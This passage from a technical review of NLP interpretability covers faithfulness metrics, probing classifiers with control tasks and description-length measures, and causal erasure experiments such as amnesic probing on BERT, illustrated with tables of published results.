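where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ω is one comparison, ℓ is the assessment and A is the aggregation. The table shows how four metrics fill in the form.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The probability should stay high | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The probability should fall | None needed |
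| Infidelity | Many changed inputs | The word scores should predict the change in probability | Average of the squared errors |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input without random sets of words, all sets the same size | Record the drop and the sum of the missing words' scores | Correlation between the two |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ in the first two choices. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation can use the same deletions and still disagree, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If an attribution's scores were in the right proportions but all ten times too large, its correlation would be perfect but its infidelity would be very high.

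Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, but only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate, and the usual forms of explanation leave the claim unstated. A rationale can be read as claiming that its words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. An attribution can be read as predicting the effect of each deletion or as only ranking the words. Someone has to choose between these readings, and Shanklin and colleagues hold that the choice depends on what people will use the explanation for.

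For the review "great, superb, fun", a reader should use sufficiency to find out whether one word alone could have produced the prediction, and comprehensiveness to find out what would happen if the reviewer took a word out.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their account to a case in which the law requires faithful explanations. A US lender who refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find these reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, uses a version of SHAP to divide the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest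 shares.

One choice is which reference profile to compare the applicant with. The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and it should help the applicant qualify next time. Shanklin and colleagues argue that both purposes call for a reference close to the line between approval and refusal. An example in the official interpretation similarly compares applicants with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

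How the procedure should treat factors that act together is less clear. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but only when both are present. Late payments and recent credit applications independently add 3 and 2.5 points. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. But because the 4 points depend on both interacting factors being present, an applicant who fixed just one of them would remove all 4, while fixing late payments would remove only 3 and fixing recent applications only 2.5. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

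Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem appears to matter. Comprehensiveness is so low for "great" for the same reason, since "superb" alone is enough to support the same prediction. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both situations. Their analysis supports one choice of reference over another but does not settle how to handle interactions, assessment or aggregation. Their framework is still more useful to an auditor than a score alone, because it shows which choices the lender needs to justify.

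### Measurement error or different questions

Other researchers treat disagreement between metrics mainly as a fault in the measurements. Tomsett and colleagues call the metrics they tested unreliable. Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as "measurement uncertainty" and reporting it, although they also suspect that their two metrics capture different aspects of faithfulness. If every metric is a noisy measurement of the same quantity, it makes sense to use several and see where they agree.

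Shanklin and colleagues reply that better measurement would not make the metrics agree. They prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness by comparing three attributions of the same output from an artificial model with four input features. The scores contain no noise, yet a different attribution scores best on each metric.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
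|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Attribution A predicts the effect of removing each feature perfectly, yet its top two features are the worst pair on both of the other metrics. Averaging the metrics would not help, because the average would not measure any of the three properties that they measure separately. In the review example, we could subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness and get −0.13 for "great" and −0.22 for "fun". "Great" would score higher, but we could not tell from the score whether "great" is enough for the prediction or whether the model depends on it.

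One way to separate the two explanations is to ask whether a conflict would remain if the metrics were computed exactly on natural inputs. The conflict over "great" and "fun" would remain. Some of the reversal that Tomsett and colleagues found probably would too, since replacing the most relevant pixels and replacing the least relevant ones test different claims. The difference between using random colours and using the average colour looks more like measurement error, because both simulate a missing pixel imperfectly. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, including what to put in place of a removed feature, could fit either explanation. They also do not deny that unnatural inputs can distort a score. Their proof shows that metrics can disagree without any error, but not how much of the disagreement in published experiments arises this way.

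Their account is also limited because all eight metrics judge an explanation only by the model's outputs, on the original input and on altered ones. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs as the explanation describes. This is closer to the "true reasoning process" in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. An explanation can be faithful on one view but not the other, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which use quite different steps to produce the same sorted list from any input. If two language models gave identical outputs for every input but computed them differently, all eight metrics would give an explanation the same score for both models, even if it correctly described the workings of only one.

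## Probing for syntax and meaning

Deletion tests use only a model's outputs, while probes are small classifiers that researchers train on its internal representations. But a probe's accuracy is a score on a syntactic or semantic task, and El Zini and Awad warn that such scores cannot directly imply explainability.

### From a frozen model to a score

Suppose we want to know whether a model's internal state after "The keys to the cabinet" contains the number of the subject. The procedure has five steps:

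1. Freeze the model, so that its weights stay the same from here on.
2. Run it on many sentences and store the vector it computes for each one at a chosen layer.
3. Label each vector with the number of the sentence's subject, using annotations from linguists or an automatic parser.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the vector alone.
5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on vectors from sentences that were not in its training data.

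The simplest classifier is linear. It computes w · x + b, where x is the vector and w and b are learned in training, and predicts "plural" if the result is above zero. A multilayer probe is a small neural network with one or more hidden layers, so it can also detect patterns that no single weighted sum captures.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, built ten probing tasks for vectors that represent whole sentences. The tasks range from estimating a sentence's length to detecting whether its two clauses have been swapped. Each has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, split evenly among the possible answers. In the subject number task, no subject noun appears in both the training and the test data, so a probe cannot succeed by remembering that "keys" is plural.

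If a probe for verb tense succeeds, Conneau and colleagues infer that the network stores tense in a readable form. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a growing body of work that goes further and uses probes to find out what information a model relies on. Concluding that a model relies on a property requires assuming that the probe read the property from the vector instead of computing it itself, and that the model uses it too.

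### Networks that have learned nothing

One way to check the first assumption is to probe a network that could not have learned any grammar. Conneau and colleagues included LSTMs with weights still at their random starting values, where only the input word vectors had been trained beforehand. The table gives probe accuracy, in percent, for one type of LSTM.

| Property | Most common answer | Average of the word vectors | Random LSTM | LSTM trained to translate English into French |
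|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Main parts of the sentence, in order | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Has someone replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

Training an LSTM to translate added 0.3 points to its score on tense and nothing to its score on unsuitable words. Another LSTM, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 80.7% on whether the subject was singular or plural, worse than the random network.

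The averaged word vectors contain no information about word order, so they cannot show which noun is the subject. They still reach 82.1% on subject number because the subject's number is also the more common number in 75.9% of the test sentences. A probe with a good score on this task may therefore have learned to detect whether most of the nouns are plural, which does not help with "The keys to the cabinet", where one noun is plural and the other is singular.

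In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that random networks likely do so well because their probes get so much training data. They trained probes to predict parts of speech and a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. With all the training data, probes on an untrained LSTM scored only 3 points below those on the best trained model for parts of speech, and 8 points below for the finer tags. With 1% of the data, the best trained model lost 2 and 9 points, respectively, while the untrained LSTM fell below a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag.

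An untrained network with random weights scrambles its input but discards little of it, so a probe can still identify nearby words from its vectors. With enough examples, the probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to name a neighbouring word, and the probe on the untrained LSTM did better than those on any trained model. A probe's score on a trained model therefore means little without the same probe's score on an untrained one, and the gap between the two scores depends on how much data the probe was trained on.

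### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that memorises words can appear to have found grammatical information. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb", whatever role "walk" has in the sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure a probe's ability to memorise.

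They keep the model and the probe but replace the linguistic labels with random ones. Each word in the vocabulary receives a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence, so "keys" might always count as an adverb and "cabinet" as a preposition. No grammatical knowledge helps to predict these labels, and the probe has to learn them word by word. The result gives a measure called selectivity:

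selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 that consists of LSTMs, using about 40,000 training sentences and 45 part-of-speech tags.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

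A probe with two large hidden layers had a selectivity of 4.2. All these probes look equivalent on the linguistic task alone, but the large ones can learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary. Shrinking the hidden layer made them more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably improve the selectivity of the large ones. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, so it can also memorise a great deal.

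Results for syntactic links were worse. A probe with one hidden layer found the word that each word depends on in 92.3% of cases. In the matching control task, a random rule attaches each word to itself, to the first word or to the last. The probe got 93.0% of these right, so its selectivity was −0.7. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real links. Some information about sentence structure may therefore be present in a form that the simpler probe cannot read, and a researcher who always chose the most selective probe might miss it.

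Selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), and the second was hardly better than an untrained network (96.3%). But selectivity was highest on the second layer (31.4), compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode there.

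This explanation also points to a weakness in the measure. A control label depends only on which word it belongs to, so a probe will do better on the control task when the representation makes words easy to identify. High control accuracy may therefore reflect the representation as much as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks for a similar reason. Its probe, which adds a prompt to a language model, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score for real parts of speech. It would have ranked last among the probes compared if they were judged by selectivity, although it ranked first on another test in the same paper.

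Selectivity is still used despite this. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, presents it as the check on whether a probe's accuracy reflects the representation. It is a good check against memorising words, but it would not expose the probe that detects mostly plural nouns, because counting plurals does not help a probe predict a random label for each word.

### Nothing in the vector that was not in the sentence

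Hewitt and Liang ask whether an accurate probe has found linguistic structure in the representation or has "just learned the task". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reply that there is no difference. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much a representation R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

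I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For English parts of speech, H(T) is about 3.61 bits. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(T | R) in the long run. Subtracting this error from H(T) therefore gives an underestimate of the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest error gives the closest estimate.

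On this view, researchers have no reason to prefer simple probes or to penalise memorisation. Pimentel and colleagues point out that people also memorise words when they learn a language. They also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about one error. In the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural name, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe combined two clues, that the word is a name and that it ends in "s", into a distinction the model may not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less likely to mislead us about what the representation contains.

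Their definition, however, has the awkward consequence that BERT, a model that reads the text on both sides of each word, contains exactly as much information about the syntax of a sentence as the sentence itself does. A model computes R from the sentence S by fixed steps, which cannot add information about T, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, S can in principle be recovered from R, so no information is lost either and the two quantities are equal.

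The proof doesn't depend on anything BERT learned in training, so it would also hold for a network with random weights, as long as the network gave different sentences different representations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English rather than about the model. Representations can differ only in how easily a limited probe can extract the information, just as a letter is easier to read than an encrypted copy of it. Pimentel and colleagues urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly but don't define it themselves.

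Their experiments show why such a definition matters. They compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText vectors, which represent a word the same way in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information, because they identify the word and also reflect its context. In English, 0.23 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But in six of the eleven languages, fastText did as well or slightly better. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText.

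The true quantities cannot be in that order, so the probes must have failed to extract information that BERT's vectors contained. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) expresses the error in such a comparison as the difference between how poorly the probe fits one set of vectors and how poorly it fits the other. The comparison is reliable when the probe fits both about equally well, but a researcher cannot confirm this from the scores. BERT did better than fastText on grammatical relations such as subject and object in all eleven languages, but the gain was at most 12% of the original uncertainty.

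### Counting the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how hard a property is to extract. In their setup, Alice has both the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99, so a good probe makes the message short. But Bob also needs the probe, so the total has to include the bits needed to provide it.

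One way to include this cost is the online code. Alice sends a first small block of labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. For 45 tags, this comes to about 5.5 bits per label. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

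L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe can learn the property from few examples, even the early blocks are cheap and the total is small. Another version, the variational code, adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights, so it rewards properties that a simple probe can predict.

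Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large probe.

| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At the input layer, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the longer description length for random tags shows that predicting them takes much more effort. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at the input layer was higher for random tags in eight cases, but description length was shorter for real tags in all ten. The ranking of ELMo's first and second layers by accuracy also depended on the random seed, while the ranking by description length did not.

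Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. On a second dataset, probes for parts of speech reached 97.8% on trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the input layer. The online code was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one, about 53% longer. The online and variational codes usually agreed. One exception was the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same person or thing. On that task, the online code was shorter for ELMo's trained second layer than for the random one, but the variational code was slightly longer.

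Measuring code length answers much of the objection from information theory, because a random network may contain the same information as a trained one and still have a longer code. But the length depends on the kind of probe and how it learns, so it measures how easily that probe can extract a property, which may differ for the model's later layers. Those layers may never use a property that the probe extracts easily.

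### Properties that the model did not need

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether networks encode only what their task requires. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. They did the same for subjects and objects by keeping only singular ones. For comparison, they trained other networks on equal numbers of ordinary pairs, in which these properties varied.

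They then probed both kinds of network. The figures are for an LSTM that averages its internal states, and guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Network trained on ordinary pairs | Network trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.93% | 82.79% |
| Number of the subject | 79.53% | 78.81% |
| Number of the object | 76.11% | 75.48% |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have been useful. Much of the information they detected came from the input word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4% for a network trained on the full dataset. Even with random vectors, holding tense constant made little difference. The probe scored 63.75% after ordinary training and 63.07% after training on past-tense pairs.

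The filter's automatic labels for tense agreed with those of Conneau and colleagues only 89% of the time, so some of the supposedly constant examples may have varied. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to say whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at a random position in half of the strings. The "c" had no connection with the answer, but probes could still detect it well above chance. They were less accurate on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

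These networks were older types, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to later work. The same thing happens in at least one transformer, Pythia-70m, which does not use its plural feature across a relative clause even though a probe would presumably find the feature.

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a model can hardly rely on a property that its representations lack. But a probe may also fail because the researcher has defined the property differently from how the model encodes it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white pieces. Linear probes that classified pieces as black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece"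 and "your piece", from the point of view of the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%, so the representation had encoded the board even though the first probes did poorly.

### Parse trees and grammatical choices

If models use the syntax that probes find in them, models with more accurate probes should make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

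They trained three syntactic probes on each model to recover a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. The structural probe multiplies the vectors by a matrix B and treats the squared distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² as the number of links between words i and j. In "The keys to the cabinet", the distance from "The" should be 1 to "keys" and 2 to "cabinet", because the path to "cabinet" runs through "keys". The probe's score is the share of links it gets right. The orthogonal probe is a variant that rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each dimension. The head-word probe directly predicts which word each word depends on.

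For the models' behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, whose 67 test sets each contain 1,000 minimal pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. They then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
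| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe score accounts for. Adjusted R² can fall slightly below zero when that share is tiny. None of the three relationships was statistically significant, and the strongest accounted for about 5% of the variation.

Agarwal and colleagues also looked at BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately. Only anaphor agreement, the choice between words such as "themselves" and "herself", had a significant relationship with a probe score. The relationship was significant for both the structural probe (p = 0.019) and the orthogonal probe (p = 0.002). For subject-verb agreement, the slope for the structural probe was slightly negative and far from significant.

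They doubt even the result for anaphors because of a control probe trained to recover similarities between words regardless of context. This probe should have had nothing to do with grammar, but its score was significantly related to the models' accuracy on irregular word forms. With so many comparisons, a single match between a probe and a phenomenon may mean very little.

Many links in a parse tree are irrelevant to a given choice, so Agarwal and colleagues also examined the link that ought to matter, such as the one between subject and verb, in four difficult test sets. In three of them, for most models, the probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the pair in only about 40% to 60% of cases. The researchers also found that only 8 of the 67 test sets had at least five models whose parse scores were significantly higher on the pairs they got right than on those they got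 wrong.

### How far the null result reaches

The structural probe's p-value of 0.117 does not rule out a relationship between parse scores and BLiMP scores. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for β₁ of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a model with a parse score 10 points higher would do 3 points better on BLiMP, which would be a useful relationship. The models also all did well on BLiMP, and the small differences between their scores make a relationship hard to detect. The interval is probably too narrow, because the 32 models include four versions of GPT-2 and four of T5, which are not independent cases.

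The result also concerns a particular kind of probe, one that recovers parse trees. To write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", a model needs information about whether the subject is singular or plural. It may obtain this without building anything like a full parse tree, so the quality of the tree need not predict the choice of verb. The probes also used the layer where parsing worked best, usually in the first half of the model, while the prediction comes from the last layer, and the information may have changed by then. Agarwal and colleagues note that they used only English benchmarks and did not intervene on the models.

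Other probes may track behaviour better. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) compares a probe's errors with the model Llama3-8B's answers to questions about how the things in a text are related. When the probe more often mistook the type of a relation, the model also did worse on the questions. The probe's errors about whether a relation existed at all did not correlate with the model's answers. This is a correlation in one model, but it shows that the null result does not apply to every probe.

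For these models, the null result rules out using a parse-tree probe as a substitute for testing grammatical behaviour. Earlier evidence supports this. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues found that their LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did best on practical tasks, although their LSTMs trained to translate did better on most of the probes.

### What probes are good for

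Probes measure what is available in a representation, and sometimes that is all a researcher needs. Many people use a model's vectors as the input to another system. Ravichander and colleagues accept that these people can use probing to find out what information the vectors contain, however it got there and whether or not the original model used it. Probing also takes little computation, since it needs only the stored vectors and a small classifier, so researchers can compare many models, layers and languages.

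*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for probing. Agarwal and colleagues call behavioural tests such as BLiMP the gold standard for syntactic knowledge. Li and Kim argue that the probabilities those tests rely on are a doubtful measure, because they also depend on word frequency, sentence length and plausibility. They therefore looked for grammaticality in the internal states of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

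Their probe is unlikely to have learned the task by itself. It subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences, μ₀, from that of the grammatical ones, μ₁, to get θ = μ₁ − μ₀. It classifies a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x is above zero. Li and Kim usually fitted the probe to 1,600 sentences, repeated this 100 times with different samples, and compared the results with probes fitted to shuffled labels. They counted a probe as successful only if it was significantly better than the shuffled ones and at least 5% above them.

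They used another control to help choose this threshold. In "These dogs likes to jump", the error appears only at "likes", so a probe should detect no error at "dogs". On words before the error, probes scored between −2.62% and 1.65%, well under the threshold.

Li and Kim report that the models robustly encode grammaticality. The direction that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones generalised across many grammatical phenomena and, to some degree, across languages. Other properties such as plausibility did not fully account for the separation. This is much better evidence of encoding than a high score on one dataset. But Li and Kim chose only models that already did better than chance on BLiMP, so their study was not designed to show whether the encoding distinguishes models that have learned the grammar from those that have not. Also, a model's state may encode the error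 after it reads "These dogs likes", even if the same direction plays no part in choosing "like" when the model writes the sentence itself.

Tests on new data are important because held-out text from the same collection has the same quirks as the training text. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe trained on BLiMP was nearly perfect on a separate set of artificially altered sentences. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for the proficiency of language learners did worse on new collections. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.587 on texts from familiar collections and 0.379 on texts from new ones, where they were only 0.043 better than a baseline. The paper suggests that the probes had learned to recognise a text's language and topic, which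 correlated with proficiency in the original collections.

Lee and colleagues conclude from such differences that a claim of linear representation, which is what a linear probe tests, is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the property and dataset. Evidence about one model's last layer does not automatically apply to its middle layers or to later models. Li and Kim partly meet this requirement by testing many models and phenomena, which would be hard to do with slower methods.

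Probes can also suggest hypotheses about how a model works. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) constructs linear probes for the subject, verb and object from a theory that a sentence's vector combines pairs of fillers and roles, such as "dog" with the role of subject. It then compares them with ordinary trained probes. A constructed probe that works supports a specific claim about how the model stores the sentence, while an ordinary probe's accuracy supports only the claim that the sentence is stored in some format.

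In other work, the labels come from experiments on the model. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run (a patch) and uses probes to predict whether the patch will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore adapts Hewitt and Liang's control by shuffling the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe for whether a subject is singular or plural could likewise suggest a direction for flipping a model's state, as Schiffman did.

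## Locating information inside the model and intervening on it

A word embedding's high score on part-of-speech tagging does not show which of its dimensions encode part of speech. El Zini and Awad make this objection and add that anyone who knows which dimensions encode gender or race can remove them, so that systems built on the embedding cannot use them.

### Dimensions, neurons, heads and layers

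Researchers look for information at several scales. The smallest is a single dimension of a vector, or a neuron, which is one number the network computes. A researcher can compare its value with a property across many sentences, or set it to zero and see what the network gets wrong. For example, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues looked for cells that track line length, brackets and quotation marks in a network that reads text one character at a time.

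To study an attention head, which is larger than a neuron, researchers compare its weights with the links in a parse tree or switch the head off. The coarsest scale is the layer, and researchers usually train the same probe on each layer to see where it does best. A property may also lie along a direction, a weighted mixture of many dimensions, so that no single neuron holds it. Schiffman used such a direction to flip "is" to "are". According to earlier reviews that Graichen and colleagues summarise, transformers hold much of their syntactic information in the middle layers and encode some grammatical relations in specialised heads and groups of neurons.

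In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick gave probes access to all of BERT's layers and examined which ones the probes relied on. The probes relied on early layers for parts of speech and tended to rely on later layers for semantic relations. This order resembled that of older NLP systems, which tagged the words, then parsed the sentence, then interpreted it. However, the study measured where a probe can most easily extract each property, and BERT might use the property in other layers.

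Yair Lakretz and colleagues switched off the 1,300 units of an LSTM trained to predict the next word, one at a time, and tested subject-verb agreement. Two units caused notably more errors when switched off if other words separated the subject from the verb, one for singular subjects and the other for plural. Because the researchers intervened on the units, they could show that the network used them.

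Later evidence supports the finding about number units in that type of network. Because the mechanism has so few units, it can store only one subject's number at a time, so it should fail when one long dependency sits inside another. The follow-up study *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* found that the network did worse than chance on the inner dependency, while people stayed above chance.

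Pythia-70m has several plural features, which suggests that transformers store grammatical number less sparsely, but interventions still work. Graichen and colleagues describe a study in which Javier Ferrando and Marta Costa-jussà used activations from English sentences to flip the verb number that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, predicted for Spanish sentences.

### A perfect probe on an unused copy

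Finding where a network stores information does not show that the network uses it. Suppose a network stores the number of a subject twice, so that its internal state is h = (n, n), where n is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The output layer computes a score s = 4h₁ + 0h₂ and gives "are" the probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A probe that predicts "plural" whenever h₂ is above zero is always right, even though the output layer ignores h₂. The table shows what happens when we erase each coordinate for the input "The keys to the cabinet".

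| Intervention | State | Score | Probability of "are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Erase the second coordinate | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Erase the first coordinate | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |

Erasing the second coordinate does not change the output, because the coordinate's output weight is zero. Hewitt and Liang's control task would not reveal that the model ignores this coordinate. The coordinate encodes only grammatical number, so a probe could not use it to memorise random labels for individual words and would appear highly selective.

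The last row shows that a probe can find information that a model can no longer use. With the first coordinate removed, the network does no better than chance, yet the probe on the second coordinate still predicts the subject's number perfectly.

### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this sort of erasure into a general test. Real properties rarely occupy one coordinate, so the method uses probes to find what to erase:

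1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the model's vectors.
2. Remove the part of each vector that lies along the probe's direction. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the vector h becomes h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Feed the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure how well it still predicts words.

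The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP removes one direction per label in each round, so it can do a lot of damage. To erase 41 types of grammatical relation, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. Removing that many would harm almost any model, whatever the directions represented. They therefore also tried removing the same number of random directions, and concluded that BERT used a property only if erasing it did more harm than the random removal.

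To check whether the erased property accounted for the damage, they also added its correct labels to the altered vectors and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

Without any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Words correct after erasing the property | Words correct after random removal |
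|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the final layer. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with a property's importance (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a good probe score does not guarantee that the model uses the information.

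In this experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. In a harder version that hid each word, BERT was right 57% of the time. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy to 33%, compared with 55% after removing random directions. Accuracy fell to 4.7% both after erasing information about grammatical relations and after removing random directions, so that comparison gives no evidence about relations.

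Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT mainly reduced its accuracy on grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners, such as "the", dropped from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns dropped only from 43% to 34%. BERT now predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and", and "final" where it had predicted "a".

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from one layer at a time to test the order that Tenney and colleagues had found. With the words visible, erasing parts of speech did the most harm in layer 11 of 12, lowering performance by 41 points, although Tenney's probes had relied on early layers for this property. *LEACE* (2023), which used a more precise method of erasure, also found the effect concentrated in layer 11. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, the important layers were layer 12 and those around layer 3. Named-entity types fit Tenney's order better, since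 the last layers mattered most for them. Elazar and Tenney used different sizes of BERT, so the comparison is not exact. Tenney's order is still useful for showing where properties are easy to extract, but it does not reliably show where BERT uses them.

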